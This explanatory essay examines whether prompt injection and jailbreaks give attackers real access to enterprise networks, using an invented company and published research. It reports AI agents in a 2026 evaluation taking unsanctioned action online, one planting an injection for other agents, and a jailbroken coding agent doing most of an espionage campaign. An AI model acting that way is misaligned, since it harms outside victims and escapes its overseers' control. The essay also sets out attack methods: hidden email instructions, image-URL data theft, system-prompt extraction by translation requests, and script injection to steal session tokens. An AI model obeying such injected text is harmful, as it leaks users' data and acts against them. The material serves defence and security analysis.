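# Is prompt injection a practical threat to enterprise networks, or mainly a problem with what the model says?

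## What prompt injection and jailbreaks are, and what counts as getting into a network

Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. It became a security problem once companies built models into software that reads mail, searches files and acts on the results, because strangers write much of what such software reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or told it to refuse.

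Security specialists disagree about how much harm prompt injection and jailbreaks can do. Some think they offer a way into a company's computers. Others think they mostly spoil the model's answers, or blame any damage on the software and permissions around the model. Part of the disagreement is over words, because writers on AI and writers on networks often use "access" to mean different events.

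### How an application feeds a model

When an employee types a question into a company assistant, the software around the model assembles a much longer text. The developer's standing instructions usually come first, then the conversation so far and the new request, then any documents the software has fetched. The text also includes the results from any tools the model has already used, such as a calendar or a search engine. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and produces a continuation one token at a time.

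The software determines what happens to the continuation. It may just display the text on the screen, or it may parse it, for instance by extracting a score from the reply and writing it to a recruitment database. The reply may also contain a tool call, which gives the name of a function and the values to run it with, such as "send message", a recipient and a body. If the tool call has the right form, ordinary code, rather than the model itself, runs the function and sends the message.

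The integration is everything around the model in an application: its tools, data connections, credentials, permissions and the code that uses its output. An agent is a model that can call tools and take several steps by itself, and each result goes back into the stream before the next step. The web security survey *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user sees only the interface, with a database, a retrieval service and further application logic behind it, and that a weakness in one layer can cause harm in another.

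Developers wrap each part of the token stream in role tags, short markers for system instructions, user text, the model's own reasoning, its answers and tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking, in which system instructions outrank the user and the model should treat tool output as information rather than commands. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same stream. A database can keep a command apart from the data it works on, but a language model, as David C explains, has no such internal division and only predicts the next token. Training can make a model favour the labelled instructions but cannot guarantee that it will.

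Ye and colleagues found that writing style can override role tags in a model's internal representation of text. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag was present. Because the passages were identical under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags themselves. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, running on the open model gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. In that last case, the classifier gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text.

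The same measure correlated with the success of real attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. A second experiment supports the view that this confusion helps cause the attacks to succeed. The researchers inserted fake reasoning, written in a model's characteristic style, into prompts. When they reworded it to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The classifier needs access to a model's internals, so the direct measurements cover only models that outsiders can inspect, and the degree of confusion may differ in closed commercial models.

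### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted an experiment with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. The prompt asked for a translation from English to French, but the text to be translated was an instruction to ignore those directions and output "Haha pwned!!" instead, which GPT-3 did. The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the trick after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Applications of the time joined a fixed instruction and the user's text into a single string, so anyone who could enter text could also give the model instructions. Within days people had used the trick to make a recruitment company's Twitter bot reveal its own instructions. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, noted that he had coined the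 term but had not discovered the flaw.

Those were direct injections, in which the attacker was the user typing to the model. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can also inject instructions without using the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in a page, email or file, and the victim is the user for whom the model later reads it. An attacker can push a poisoned web page up the search rankings, send an email to someone whose mail client uses a model, or put instructions into a code library that a programming assistant will import. Greshake and colleagues found that text invisible to a human reader still worked when Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, read the page from the browser's sidebar. A short first injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

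Indirect prompt injection is more worrying for a company because the attacker needs no account, only somewhere to leave text that the assistant will read. It also takes little effort to repeat. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) note in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a single poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

A jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, targets the refusals that developers build into a model by training or by instruction. A person who coaxes a chatbot into explaining how to make cocaine has jailbroken it, even though the prompt contains no third party's text. Jailbreaks can have large consequences without any injection. Willison (2026) records that in June 2026 a jailbreak of an Anthropic model triggered a US government directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

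There has never been an agreed definition of prompt injection. Under Willison's strict definition from March 2024, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted and untrusted text. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, uses a much looser definition. Its August 2026 list covers any input, even a legitimate user's, that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). That includes most jailbreaks. Ye and colleagues' definition falls between the two, counting a chat jailbreak as an injection only when the user's message imitates a more privileged role. Two organisations that publish figures for "prompt injection" may therefore be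 counting different things.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are often used together, but an injection does not need a jailbreak. Willison imagines an email assistant named Marvin. A stranger emails its owner a message telling Marvin to search the mailbox for "password reset", forward the results to an address the stranger supplies, then delete the forwards and the original message. Searching, forwarding and deleting are ordinary tasks for an email assistant, so no rule against dangerous content applies, and the only thing wrong with the request is who made it. A model that refuses every question about weapons could still forward the mailbox. Brodt and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the usual second step, but they agree that the injection alone may be enough when the injected text asks for something the model would do anyway.

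### What it means to get into a network

A company's network is a collection of machines, accounts and services that accept requests from one another that they would refuse from outsiders. An attacker starts outside, and their first entry is called initial access. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods, describes initial access as gaining a foothold within a network. It gives targeted phishing emails and weaknesses in public web servers as typical routes.

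Credentials are what a system accepts as proof of identity, such as passwords, keys and the tokens that keep a browser logged in. Programs hold credentials as well as people. MITRE describes an early case involving MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to answer mathematics questions. Prompt injection exposed the host machine's environment variables, where programs often store secrets, and the key the application used to access GPT-3. Anyone with that key could have run up charges on MathGPT's account.

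Remote code execution means running the attacker's program on someone else's machine. Attackers value it because the program can do anything that the account it runs under is allowed to do. The first machine they reach is seldom the one they want, so they try to go from one compromised machine or account to others, which is called lateral movement. For example, they might use an administrator's password stored on a receptionist's laptop to get into the payroll server.

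Writers on AI use "initial access" differently. In ATLAS, MITRE's second catalogue, which covers attacks on AI, the term means gaining access to the AI system. The ATLAS entry *LLM Prompt Injection* therefore describes an injection as a possible initial access vector "to the LLM". Brodt and colleagues consider initial access complete once the attacker's words are in the context window, the stretch of text the model is currently working on. By that standard, a junk email with one hidden sentence achieves initial access as soon as an assistant loads it, which would not yet count as initial access under ATT&CK.

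The meaning of "lateral movement" has changed in the same way. Brodt and colleagues use it for an injection that spreads between applications, agents or users. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word in which hidden instructions in a source document make Copilot copy them into the document it is drafting, which can then infect the next one. The attack could spread through a whole company without the attacker controlling any of its machines, so it would count as lateral movement in this newer sense but not in the original one.

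### Five levels of reach

Whether a model followed the attacker's text is one fact about an attack. How far the attacker then got is another, and five levels describe it:

1. altered text;
2. data the application can read;
3. actions with the application's permissions;
4. code run on a machine;
5. access to other systems in the network.

Tarn Pumps, an invented company, has an AI assistant that reads staff mail, searches the shared files and can send messages. An outsider emails a purchasing clerk a quotation that contains a paragraph of white text on a white background. The next morning the clerk asks the assistant to summarise the new mail.

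At the first level, the hidden paragraph makes the summary state that a regular supplier has changed its bank account. This requires only that the integration put outsiders' mail in the same input as the clerk's request and show the clerk the result, which almost any mail assistant does. The clerk may then pay the wrong account, and Tarn may lose more money than it would in many break-ins. The levels measure how far an attack gets into the company's systems, which is a poor guide to what it costs.

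The second level needs the assistant's file search to be available while it handles the stranger's email. In the injected paragraph, the attacker now tells the model to find next year's price list. The attacker gains nothing if the list only appears in the clerk's summary, so the attack also needs exfiltration, which means getting the data to a place the attacker controls. One common method is to tell the model to end its reply with an image whose web address belongs to the attacker and contains the price list in encoded form. When the clerk's computer tries to load the image, it sends that address to the attacker's server, which logs it. According to Willison, such theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating outwards, so removing any one of them prevents it. At Tarn, a rule against loading images from unknown addresses would close this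 route, but the allowed addresses would have to be chosen carefully. In January 2026, Willison reports, the email product Superhuman leaked the contents of dozens of messages because it allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms, and a form will store data included in its address.

The attack reaches the third level if the assistant sends messages. It might forward the clerk's password-reset emails to the attacker, or write from the clerk's account to ask the finance director for a quick approval. Both would require Tarn's developers to let the assistant send email without the clerk's confirmation, and the forwarding would also require them to let it send to any recipient. David C suggests estimating the damage by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had the tools directly. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a model more functions, permissions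 or independence than its job needs. The second and third levels overlap somewhat, since forwarding an email is both an action and a leak, so an attack is classified by the furthest level it reaches.

An attacker cannot reach the fourth level through Tarn's assistant as described so far, because none of its tools runs code. That changes if the developers add a tool that writes and runs small programs to analyse spreadsheets, or if badly written surrounding software passes the model's reply to a command interpreter. An attacker gains little from running code in a disposable container with no network connection, but much more from running it on a company server. Developers often try to permit only safe commands, which is harder than it sounds. Willison describes an attack on Snowflake's Cortex agent, using a flaw that has since been fixed, in which a user asked the agent to review a code repository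 with an injection at the bottom of its introductory file. Cortex let the agent use a file-reading command without human approval, and the attacker had put other commands inside that one, so the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's program.

For an attack to reach the fifth level, the machine that runs the code has to provide a way into other systems. Suppose Tarn's spreadsheet tool runs on a server that stores the password of a service account, which programs use rather than people. If that account also has access to the payroll database, and the network lets the server connect to it, the attacker can move on to the database. The connection is sometimes much less obvious than a stored password. In the attack on the coding tool Cline that Willison recounts, the automated job that read the injected text had no access to the keys for publishing new releases, but it shared a storage cache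 with the nightly job that had them.

An attacker does not need to go through every level. If Tarn's remote-access service emails its reset links and doesn't require a second proof of identity, an attacker who gets the assistant to forward one of those emails, a third-level action, can log in as the clerk. This counts as initial access to the network, through a valid account, even though the assistant has run no code.

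The fifth level plainly counts as getting into a network. The fourth also counts if the machine belongs to the company and connects to others, but hardly counts if the machine is a sealed container at a supplier. Most of the argument is about the second and third levels, where an outsider takes the company's data or acts in its name without ever having a foothold on any of Tarn's machines. The assistant the outsider uses may run entirely on a supplier's servers.

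### Attacking an AI system, attacking with one, and breaking in by ordinary means

News coverage of "AI attacks" mixes different kinds of event. Someone who plants text for Tarn's assistant to read is attacking an AI system. Someone who has a chatbot write phishing emails, or search a company's website for flaws, is using AI to attack others, and the victim may not use AI at all. Jailbreaks often fall into the second kind, because the attacker jailbreaks their own model to get its help and sends the victim only what it produces.

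The kinds can combine. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity evaluation with internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. According to the account Willison quotes, in 122 attempts the institute found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. The agents were attacking outsiders, though no outsider had injected anything into them. Yet one of them, while trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project, hid a prompt injection in a bug report for other people's coding agents to read.

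Attackers also break into AI systems by ordinary means, such as a stolen password, an unpatched server or a tampered software package. In March 2026 a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they install, hit LiteLLM, a library that many applications use to call models. This was a conventional attack on an AI product. Brodt and colleagues also treat such cases separately, excluding conventional exploits such as memory corruption from their subject even where the result looks the same.

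Some cases are hard to classify. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode where a classifier approves commands in the user's place. The agent unpacked an archive and then ran code that loaded a standard component. That component loaded a malicious file from the archive because the file had the same name as another standard component. Rehberger put the success rate at 80%. Even a model that ignored every injected instruction would have run the attacker's file. Willison classified the attack as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader who objected that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website.

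## The view that the harm is mostly in what the model says

People who see prompt injection as mainly a content problem start from the fact that a language model only produces text, and other software carries out any action. If no such software is connected, an attacker can make the model write anything without getting access to files or passwords, so this view is right for some chatbots.

Suppose Tarn Pumps also has a chatbot on its public website that answers questions from the published catalogue. A visitor can use prompt injection to make it insult the managing director or recommend a competitor's pump, but only that visitor sees the reply. They could post a screenshot to embarrass the company, but they could also have faked the same screenshot by editing the page in their own browser. An indirect injection is worse because somebody else sees the bad text, but a model without tools that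 reads a poisoned document still produces only a misleading answer.

### What a jailbreak gains an attacker

Jailbreaks seem to fit this view even better. Google excluded them when it extended its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, to generative AI in October 2023. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on anyone else is hard to judge. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same. Any given model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks. Only the first reason concerns harm, and the other two concern the difficulty of running a reward scheme. Brown and Jaycox also wrote that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects".

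A separate argument is that the attacker could have found the material anyway. Google (2023) excluded harmful answers already available online, and OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information easy to find with a search engine.

That argument fails for some subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five biology safety questions without triggering moderation. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of the filters that protect its models against misuse for biological and similar weapons. Neither company would offer that much to prevent answers that anyone could look up.

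Attackers can also use a jailbreak to get work done rather than to get information. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) recounts a 2025 case, reported by Anthropic, in which state-sponsored hackers jailbroke Claude Code by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security firm. The agent did 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 companies, banks and government agencies. The jailbreak happened in the attackers' own session, as Brown and Jaycox describe, but the victims were other organisations. The jailbreak itself gave the hackers no access to those organisations' networks, and the agent still had to find a way into each one.

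### What the bug bounty programmes count as a security flaw

The companies that reject most jailbreak reports do pay for reports of injections that harm another user. Microsoft draws this line most clearly, in the severity classification it was using in June 2026. An injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, is rated Critical if it requires no action from the victim and Important if the victim has to click. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft calls it a content-related issue and assesses it separately under its responsible-AI principles, even though the injected words could be much the same as in the other two cases.

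The bounty rules take a similar approach. In May 2026 Microsoft excluded injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. For its 365 Copilot assistant, Microsoft asks people to report inaccurate or offensive output through its researcher portal as "AI derived harm", with no bounty. It also excludes flaws in agents that customers have designed insecurely. If Tarn's staff build an insecure agent in Copilot, an outsider who finds the flaw gets no bounty from Microsoft, even though the flaw still puts Tarn at risk.

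Google has run a separate AI bug bounty programme since October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that Google sends content problems to the feedback button inside each product because that form records the model version and the user's context, which its safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists all prompt injections as excluded, which is too broad. Google's own examples of qualifying bugs, reported in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of the victim's email to the attacker. The top basic reward, $20,000, is for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini.

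In the July 2024 wording of its security bounty, OpenAI excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they had a further, directly verifiable security impact. Its reason was that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly. In March 2026 it added a safety bounty for risks that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The safety bounty excludes general jailbreaks but accepts attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time.

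This evidence supports the content view only for injections that do no more than change what the model says. It is also fairly weak evidence of how much harm injections do, because a company writes these rules partly to keep the reports manageable. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) points out that AI flaws are hard to classify and fix because they often depend on chance and fall outside traditional threat models. Brown and Jaycox describe staff who could not reproduce a report and could not tell whether it was wrong or the attack worked only once in a hundred tries. OpenAI's 50% threshold avoids this problem. But an injection that works one time in ten would fall below the threshold, and an attacker who could email it to a thousand employees would expect about a hundred successes.

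The number of flaws that do qualify is not negligible. Google had paid a little over $50,000 for generative AI reports by December 2024. In April 2025, it awarded more than $400,000 for over 70 reports at a single AI hacking event in Tokyo, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

### Secrets in the system prompt

A chatbot with no tools may still leak secrets, because developers sometimes put passwords or keys in the system prompt, their standing instructions to the model. Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, whatever the prompt contains. That rule makes more sense given OWASP's advice that developers should not treat the system prompt as secret and should keep credentials out of it.

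Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested what happens when a developer ignores this advice. They used 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. They gave each model the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, "not through metaphor, translation, riddles, acrostics, or games". A researcher then steered an AI agent, running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, that wrote to each model as an ordinary user. An attempt succeeded only if the exact code appeared in a reply. Once a model leaked the code, the agent moved on to those that had not.

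The agent succeeded with 86% of the models that answered: 296 leaked the code and 50 did not. Another 17 could not be tested. Most of the successful attacks took a single message. A request to translate the instructions into French was enough for 116 models, even though the system prompt explicitly prohibited translation. Another 67 revealed the code when asked to rewrite their instructions in simpler English and keep the code unchanged. The agent tried the French request first, so its high count does not mean that French works better than other languages.

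The newest models from the largest companies did much better. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were among the 50 that did not leak the code. After the easy successes, another 2,700 or so conversations produced only one more leak. Newer versions were not always better, though. GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 leaked the code, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did not. A company that chooses a cheaper or older model may therefore get much weaker protection than the latest results suggest.

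In the 86% figure, a model that leaked once after many attempts counts the same as one that would leak every time. The code also had no stated purpose, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that a model might be less likely to leak something labelled as a credit-card number. They did not measure how many companies put real secrets in their system prompts, so the figure does not show how many company chatbots hold a password that could leak.

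If a company has put a secret in its chatbot's instructions, the consequences depend on what the secret opens. An attacker who gets the key to a paid AI service can run up charges, the same risk that MathGPT faced. If Tarn's developers had pasted the customer database password into the website chatbot's instructions, and the database accepted connections from the internet, the visitor who asked for a French translation could log in to it. The chatbot would have produced only text, but that text would include a valid password that the visitor could use without the chatbot.

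### Replies that a browser runs as code

Text can also do damage when another program interprets it. Web pages are written in HTML, which can contain scripts, and a script on a page can use whatever the site has stored in the visitor's browser. A well-built site therefore converts text from strangers into a harmless form before displaying it. A site that fails to do this has a cross-site scripting flaw, one of the oldest problems on the web.

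In November 2024, Johann Rehberger found a cross-site scripting flaw in DeepSeek's chat site. Rehberger asked the chatbot for a list of strings that testers use to detect such flaws, and the browser ran one of them instead of displaying it. The site kept each logged-in user's session token in the browser's local storage, where any script on the page could read it. Rehberger then wrote a prompt injection containing an encoded script and instructions that led the model to include the decoded script in its reply. When the reply appeared, the script ran and read the token. Anyone with a victim's token could use that person's account.

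For a real attack, the victim would have had to give the chatbot the attacker's text, perhaps inside a document they wanted summarised. The model needed no tools, because the page treated its reply as trusted code. The attacker could have reached the third level, acting with the victim's permissions on DeepSeek's site, but the script ran inside the web page, not as a program on a company server. The takeover would have failed if the model had ignored the injection. Displaying every reply as plain text would also have prevented it, however the model behaved. DeepSeek has since fixed the flaw.

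A browser can also leak data without running a script. Loading an image is enough, as in the theft of Tarn's price list and in EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Where the view holds

The harm is limited to what the model says if an application meets four conditions: the model has no tools, it cannot read private data, its context contains no secrets, and whatever receives its output treats it as untrusted, like text typed by a stranger. Tarn's catalogue chatbot can meet all four without losing anything its customers would miss.

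The condition about output is the easiest to break, because people and business processes receive output too. In 2023 a Chevrolet dealership's sales bot, told to agree with anything the customer said, accepted an offer of $1 for a new Tahoe and called it legally binding. The vendor withdrew the bot. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also cite researchers at 14 universities who hid requests for positive reviews in white text in their own papers, hoping to influence reviewers who used AI. Nobody got into a network in either case, so both count as content problems under this view. They could still have cost money or led to bad decisions if someone had acted on the words without checking, as the clerk at Tarn does when paying the wrong bank account. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recommend checking outputs with ordinary code and never leaving an important decision to a model alone.

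Adoption figures don't show how many company deployments still meet the four conditions. The AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that 78% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2024, but that figure doesn't distinguish a bare chatbot from an agent with access to the mail server. The bounty programmes do indicate what companies can now buy. Google's covers AI features in its office software, Microsoft's covers 365 Copilot, and OpenAI's covers agents that browse the web for their users. Microsoft (2025) described the theft of users' sensitive data as one of the most widely demonstrated effects of indirect injection in current systems. An assistant like the one that reads Tarn's staff mail fails the condition about private data by design, because the company bought it to read that mail.

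## The view that the surrounding software is the flaw

Tarn's mail assistant could do real damage, because it reads private mail and can send messages. Some security researchers accept this but think people are wrong to blame prompt injection. In November 2025, Joseph Thacker argued in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that the flaw is nearly always in what the application lets the model do. Thacker, who reports AI flaws for bounties, had previously treated injection as a flaw in its own right.

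### Thacker's argument

Thacker accepts that injection may be unavoidable. Telling the model in the system prompt to ignore instructions in outside text helps, but attackers can usually get around that.

The next premise is that an injected instruction does harm only when the application acts on the model's output. Thacker describes three flaws in an application that lets people chat with their email. In each case, an attacker sends the user an email containing a note to the AI, then waits for the user to ask for a summary. The attacker uses the note to ask the assistant for an image whose web address contains the summary, to have it email the summary to the attacker, or to have it fetch a web page with the summary in the address. Each note also tells the assistant to include a one-time login code.

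The notes are almost identical, but each flaw needs a different repair. The application can stop the image leak by asking before it loads anything external, or by loading images only from a few trusted domains. It can stop the email by making the user approve every outgoing message. The safest repair for web requests is to block them all, and a looser one is to fetch only addresses that the user has supplied. Fixing the image leak does not stop the email, so Thacker counts three separate bugs and regards the injection as the way an attacker delivers the attack.

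Thacker estimates that around 95% of cases fit this description. The estimate is based on experience, not a sample of flaws, and only a count of real vulnerabilities could confirm it. Thacker also has a practical reason for making the argument. Bounty staff often reject a report as a duplicate because an earlier one also mentions "prompt injection", even though the two bugs need different fixes. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) similarly argues that researchers should report flaws in an agent's architecture, not individual prompts that worked.

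Thacker's example of the other 5% is an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs may get it to ignore a real intrusion. Restricting its tools would not help, because the harm comes from an alert it fails to raise. A person could review everything, but then the company would not need the AI analyst.

The blogger chasepd goes further and argues that most injections with any impact are really ordinary software flaws. Suppose a car dealer's agent can call a purchase function that takes the price as an input, and a customer persuades the agent to enter $1. The purchase service should have looked up the price itself. Anyone who found the service's web address could have sent it the same request without the model. Similarly, a chatbot that gives one customer another's records must have more access than the customer it is serving. If it had only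 that customer's permissions, no prompt could make it reveal those records.

But chasepd makes an exception for powerful agents that work out of the user's sight. For example, a programmer might open a stranger's code in an editor whose agent can read the programmer's private repositories. Instructions hidden in that code could make the agent send the repositories to an attacker, who could not otherwise read them. This works only if the programmer has let the agent use the necessary tools without asking. Limiting the agent to the programmer's own permissions would not help, because the programmer is allowed to read the repositories.

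### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone has tricked it into using its authority for them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

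The compiler had authority from both the user and Tymshare, and it could not specify which it was using for a particular file. Hardy's explanation is close to Thacker's view. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with "capabilities", each of which identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users without the right to change the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

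Writers on AI agents use the term "confused deputy" in two ways. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one where the agent does something for a user that the agent has permission to do but the user does not. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the cyber agencies of five countries, gives an example that fits this definition. An employee outside the IT department asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Checking the employee's permissions would have prevented this.

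The same check would not protect Tarn's price list, because the clerk is allowed to read it. The stranger who wrote the email is not, but the software never checks the stranger's permissions. *Silent Egress* (2026) applies the term more broadly to cover such cases. In the classical problem, it is unclear whom the program is serving, whereas with a language model it is unclear what the user intended, because the agent cannot reliably tell the user's request from an instruction in the material it fetched.

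*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a decision to allow an action has to consider both who delegated the authority and where the text that prompted the action came from. A mailbox matters on both counts, since the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can send instructions to it. This complicates the claim that the surrounding software is at fault, because Tarn's assistant may have exactly the permissions the clerk needs and still use them for an outsider.

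### How prompt injection compares with older attacks

Where people locate the flaw depends partly on which older attack they compare prompt injection with. Singh and colleagues group it with confused deputy attacks, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and command injection. OpenAI calls it social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people, and compares it to phishing.

| Attack | Cause | Is there a complete fix? | How predictable is the result? | What limits the damage? |
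|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Software mixes a stranger's text into a database command | Yes, parameterised queries | The same input normally gives the same result | The permissions of the database account |
| Cross-site scripting | A web page runs a stranger's text as code | Mostly: frameworks make text harmless, apart from some edge cases | The same input normally gives the same result | What the site lets the victim's browser do |
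| Operating-system command injection | Software mixes a stranger's text into a system command | Yes, where software can keep the text separate from the command | The same input normally gives the same result | The permissions of the account running the software |
| Phishing | A person believes a false message | No | It varies between people and occasions | The person's access and any second check |
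| Prompt injection | A model receives instructions and outside text in one stream | No | It can vary between attempts with the same text | The application's data, tools and permissions |

Suppose the search page on Tarn's website puts whatever a visitor types between quotation marks in a database command. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the quoted text early, and the database treats the rest of their entry as part of the command. With a parameterised query, the software sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats a quotation mark in the text as just another character. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, notes that the MySQL database has offered this protection since 2004.

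The fix for operating-system command injection is similar. If a program has to create a folder with a name chosen by a user, CISA and FBI's *Secure by Design Alert* on these flaws recommends calling a function that only creates folders. Putting the name into a line of text for the system's command interpreter is unsafe because the interpreter may treat part of the name as a second command.

A type of flaw can persist after a fix is known, because developers still have to use the fix. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second and operating-system command injection ninth. This ranking is hard to reconcile with David C's remark that websites now rarely have SQL injection flaws. Still, a Tarn developer who finds an SQL injection flaw can remove it and be confident that it is gone.

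Developers can do the same for prompt injection only where the input has a fixed form. The CWE is MITRE's standard list of types of software flaw. Its entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, gives the example of a chatbot that takes the numbers of two entries on the list and explains the difference between them. An attacker follows one of the numbers with an instruction to write a pirate poem. The developer can stop this by rejecting any input that is not just an entry number. No such check would work for email, which can contain any text.

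Prompt injection is also less predictable than the other software attacks. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked in 50% of tests with the same user request. Even a model that resists 99.9% of attempts, which chasepd considers very good, would give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand independent tries. MITRE recommends running each test several times and testing again whenever the model changes.

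Phishing is the closest match in all these respects. OpenAI compares detecting a well-written injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In December 2025 it said prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). Training employees reduces the risk from phishing but doesn't eliminate it. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies through a year of simulated phishing emails and training. The rate of unsafe actions fell from 8.5% to 4.2% in the first six months.

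A company that expects some employees to fall for phishing can limit what one deceived employee can do, for example by requiring a second person to approve large payments. Thacker recommends similar limits for models. But people do not usually conclude that the deceived employee played no part in the attack.

### Whether a flaw needs a patch

Daniel Miessler replied to Thacker the same month in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, arguing that a vulnerability is still a vulnerability even if nobody can fix it. His example is the Pope, whose closeness to crowds is a vulnerability because it makes an attack possible, even though his job requires it. Recognising this encourages people to consider alternatives, such as a body double. Miessler thinks that calling prompt injection a vulnerability may similarly lead to new designs that separate instructions from data.

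Miessler also argues that prompt injection should be classed as a vulnerability because everyone classes SQL injection as one. In SQL injection, the database confuses a user's data with commands, and a language model similarly confuses data with instructions. MITRE's entry on prompt injection gives some support to both Miessler and Thacker. MITRE classes prompt injection as a kind of command injection, but describes the consequences as "entirely contextual", ranging from racial slurs to remote code execution if the output goes to a code interpreter. MITRE also warns that the root cause of an indirect injection or a jailbreak may be a different flaw.

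They disagree less than their titles suggest. Thacker admits that injection can sometimes be a vulnerability, and Miessler agrees that bounty reports should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact. A bounty team wants to know what to repair, but whoever is responsible for Tarn's security also needs to know what could still go wrong afterwards. Suppose Tarn blocks images from unknown addresses, requires approval for outgoing mail and turns off web requests. These changes fix all three of Thacker's bugs, but the model still follows hidden instructions. If someone later adds a calendar tool that can send invitations to outsiders, the price list could leak through an invitation. Tymshare's compiler likewise became dangerous when it gained a new permission.

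David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, agrees that prompt injection is a vulnerability but considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it encourages developers to expect a similar fix. There may never be one, because a language model does not separate commands from data internally. Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". Some risk will therefore remain however carefully they build the application, and a company that cannot tolerate that risk should consider not using a language model. Miessler also sees no equivalent of parameterised queries for ordinary language.

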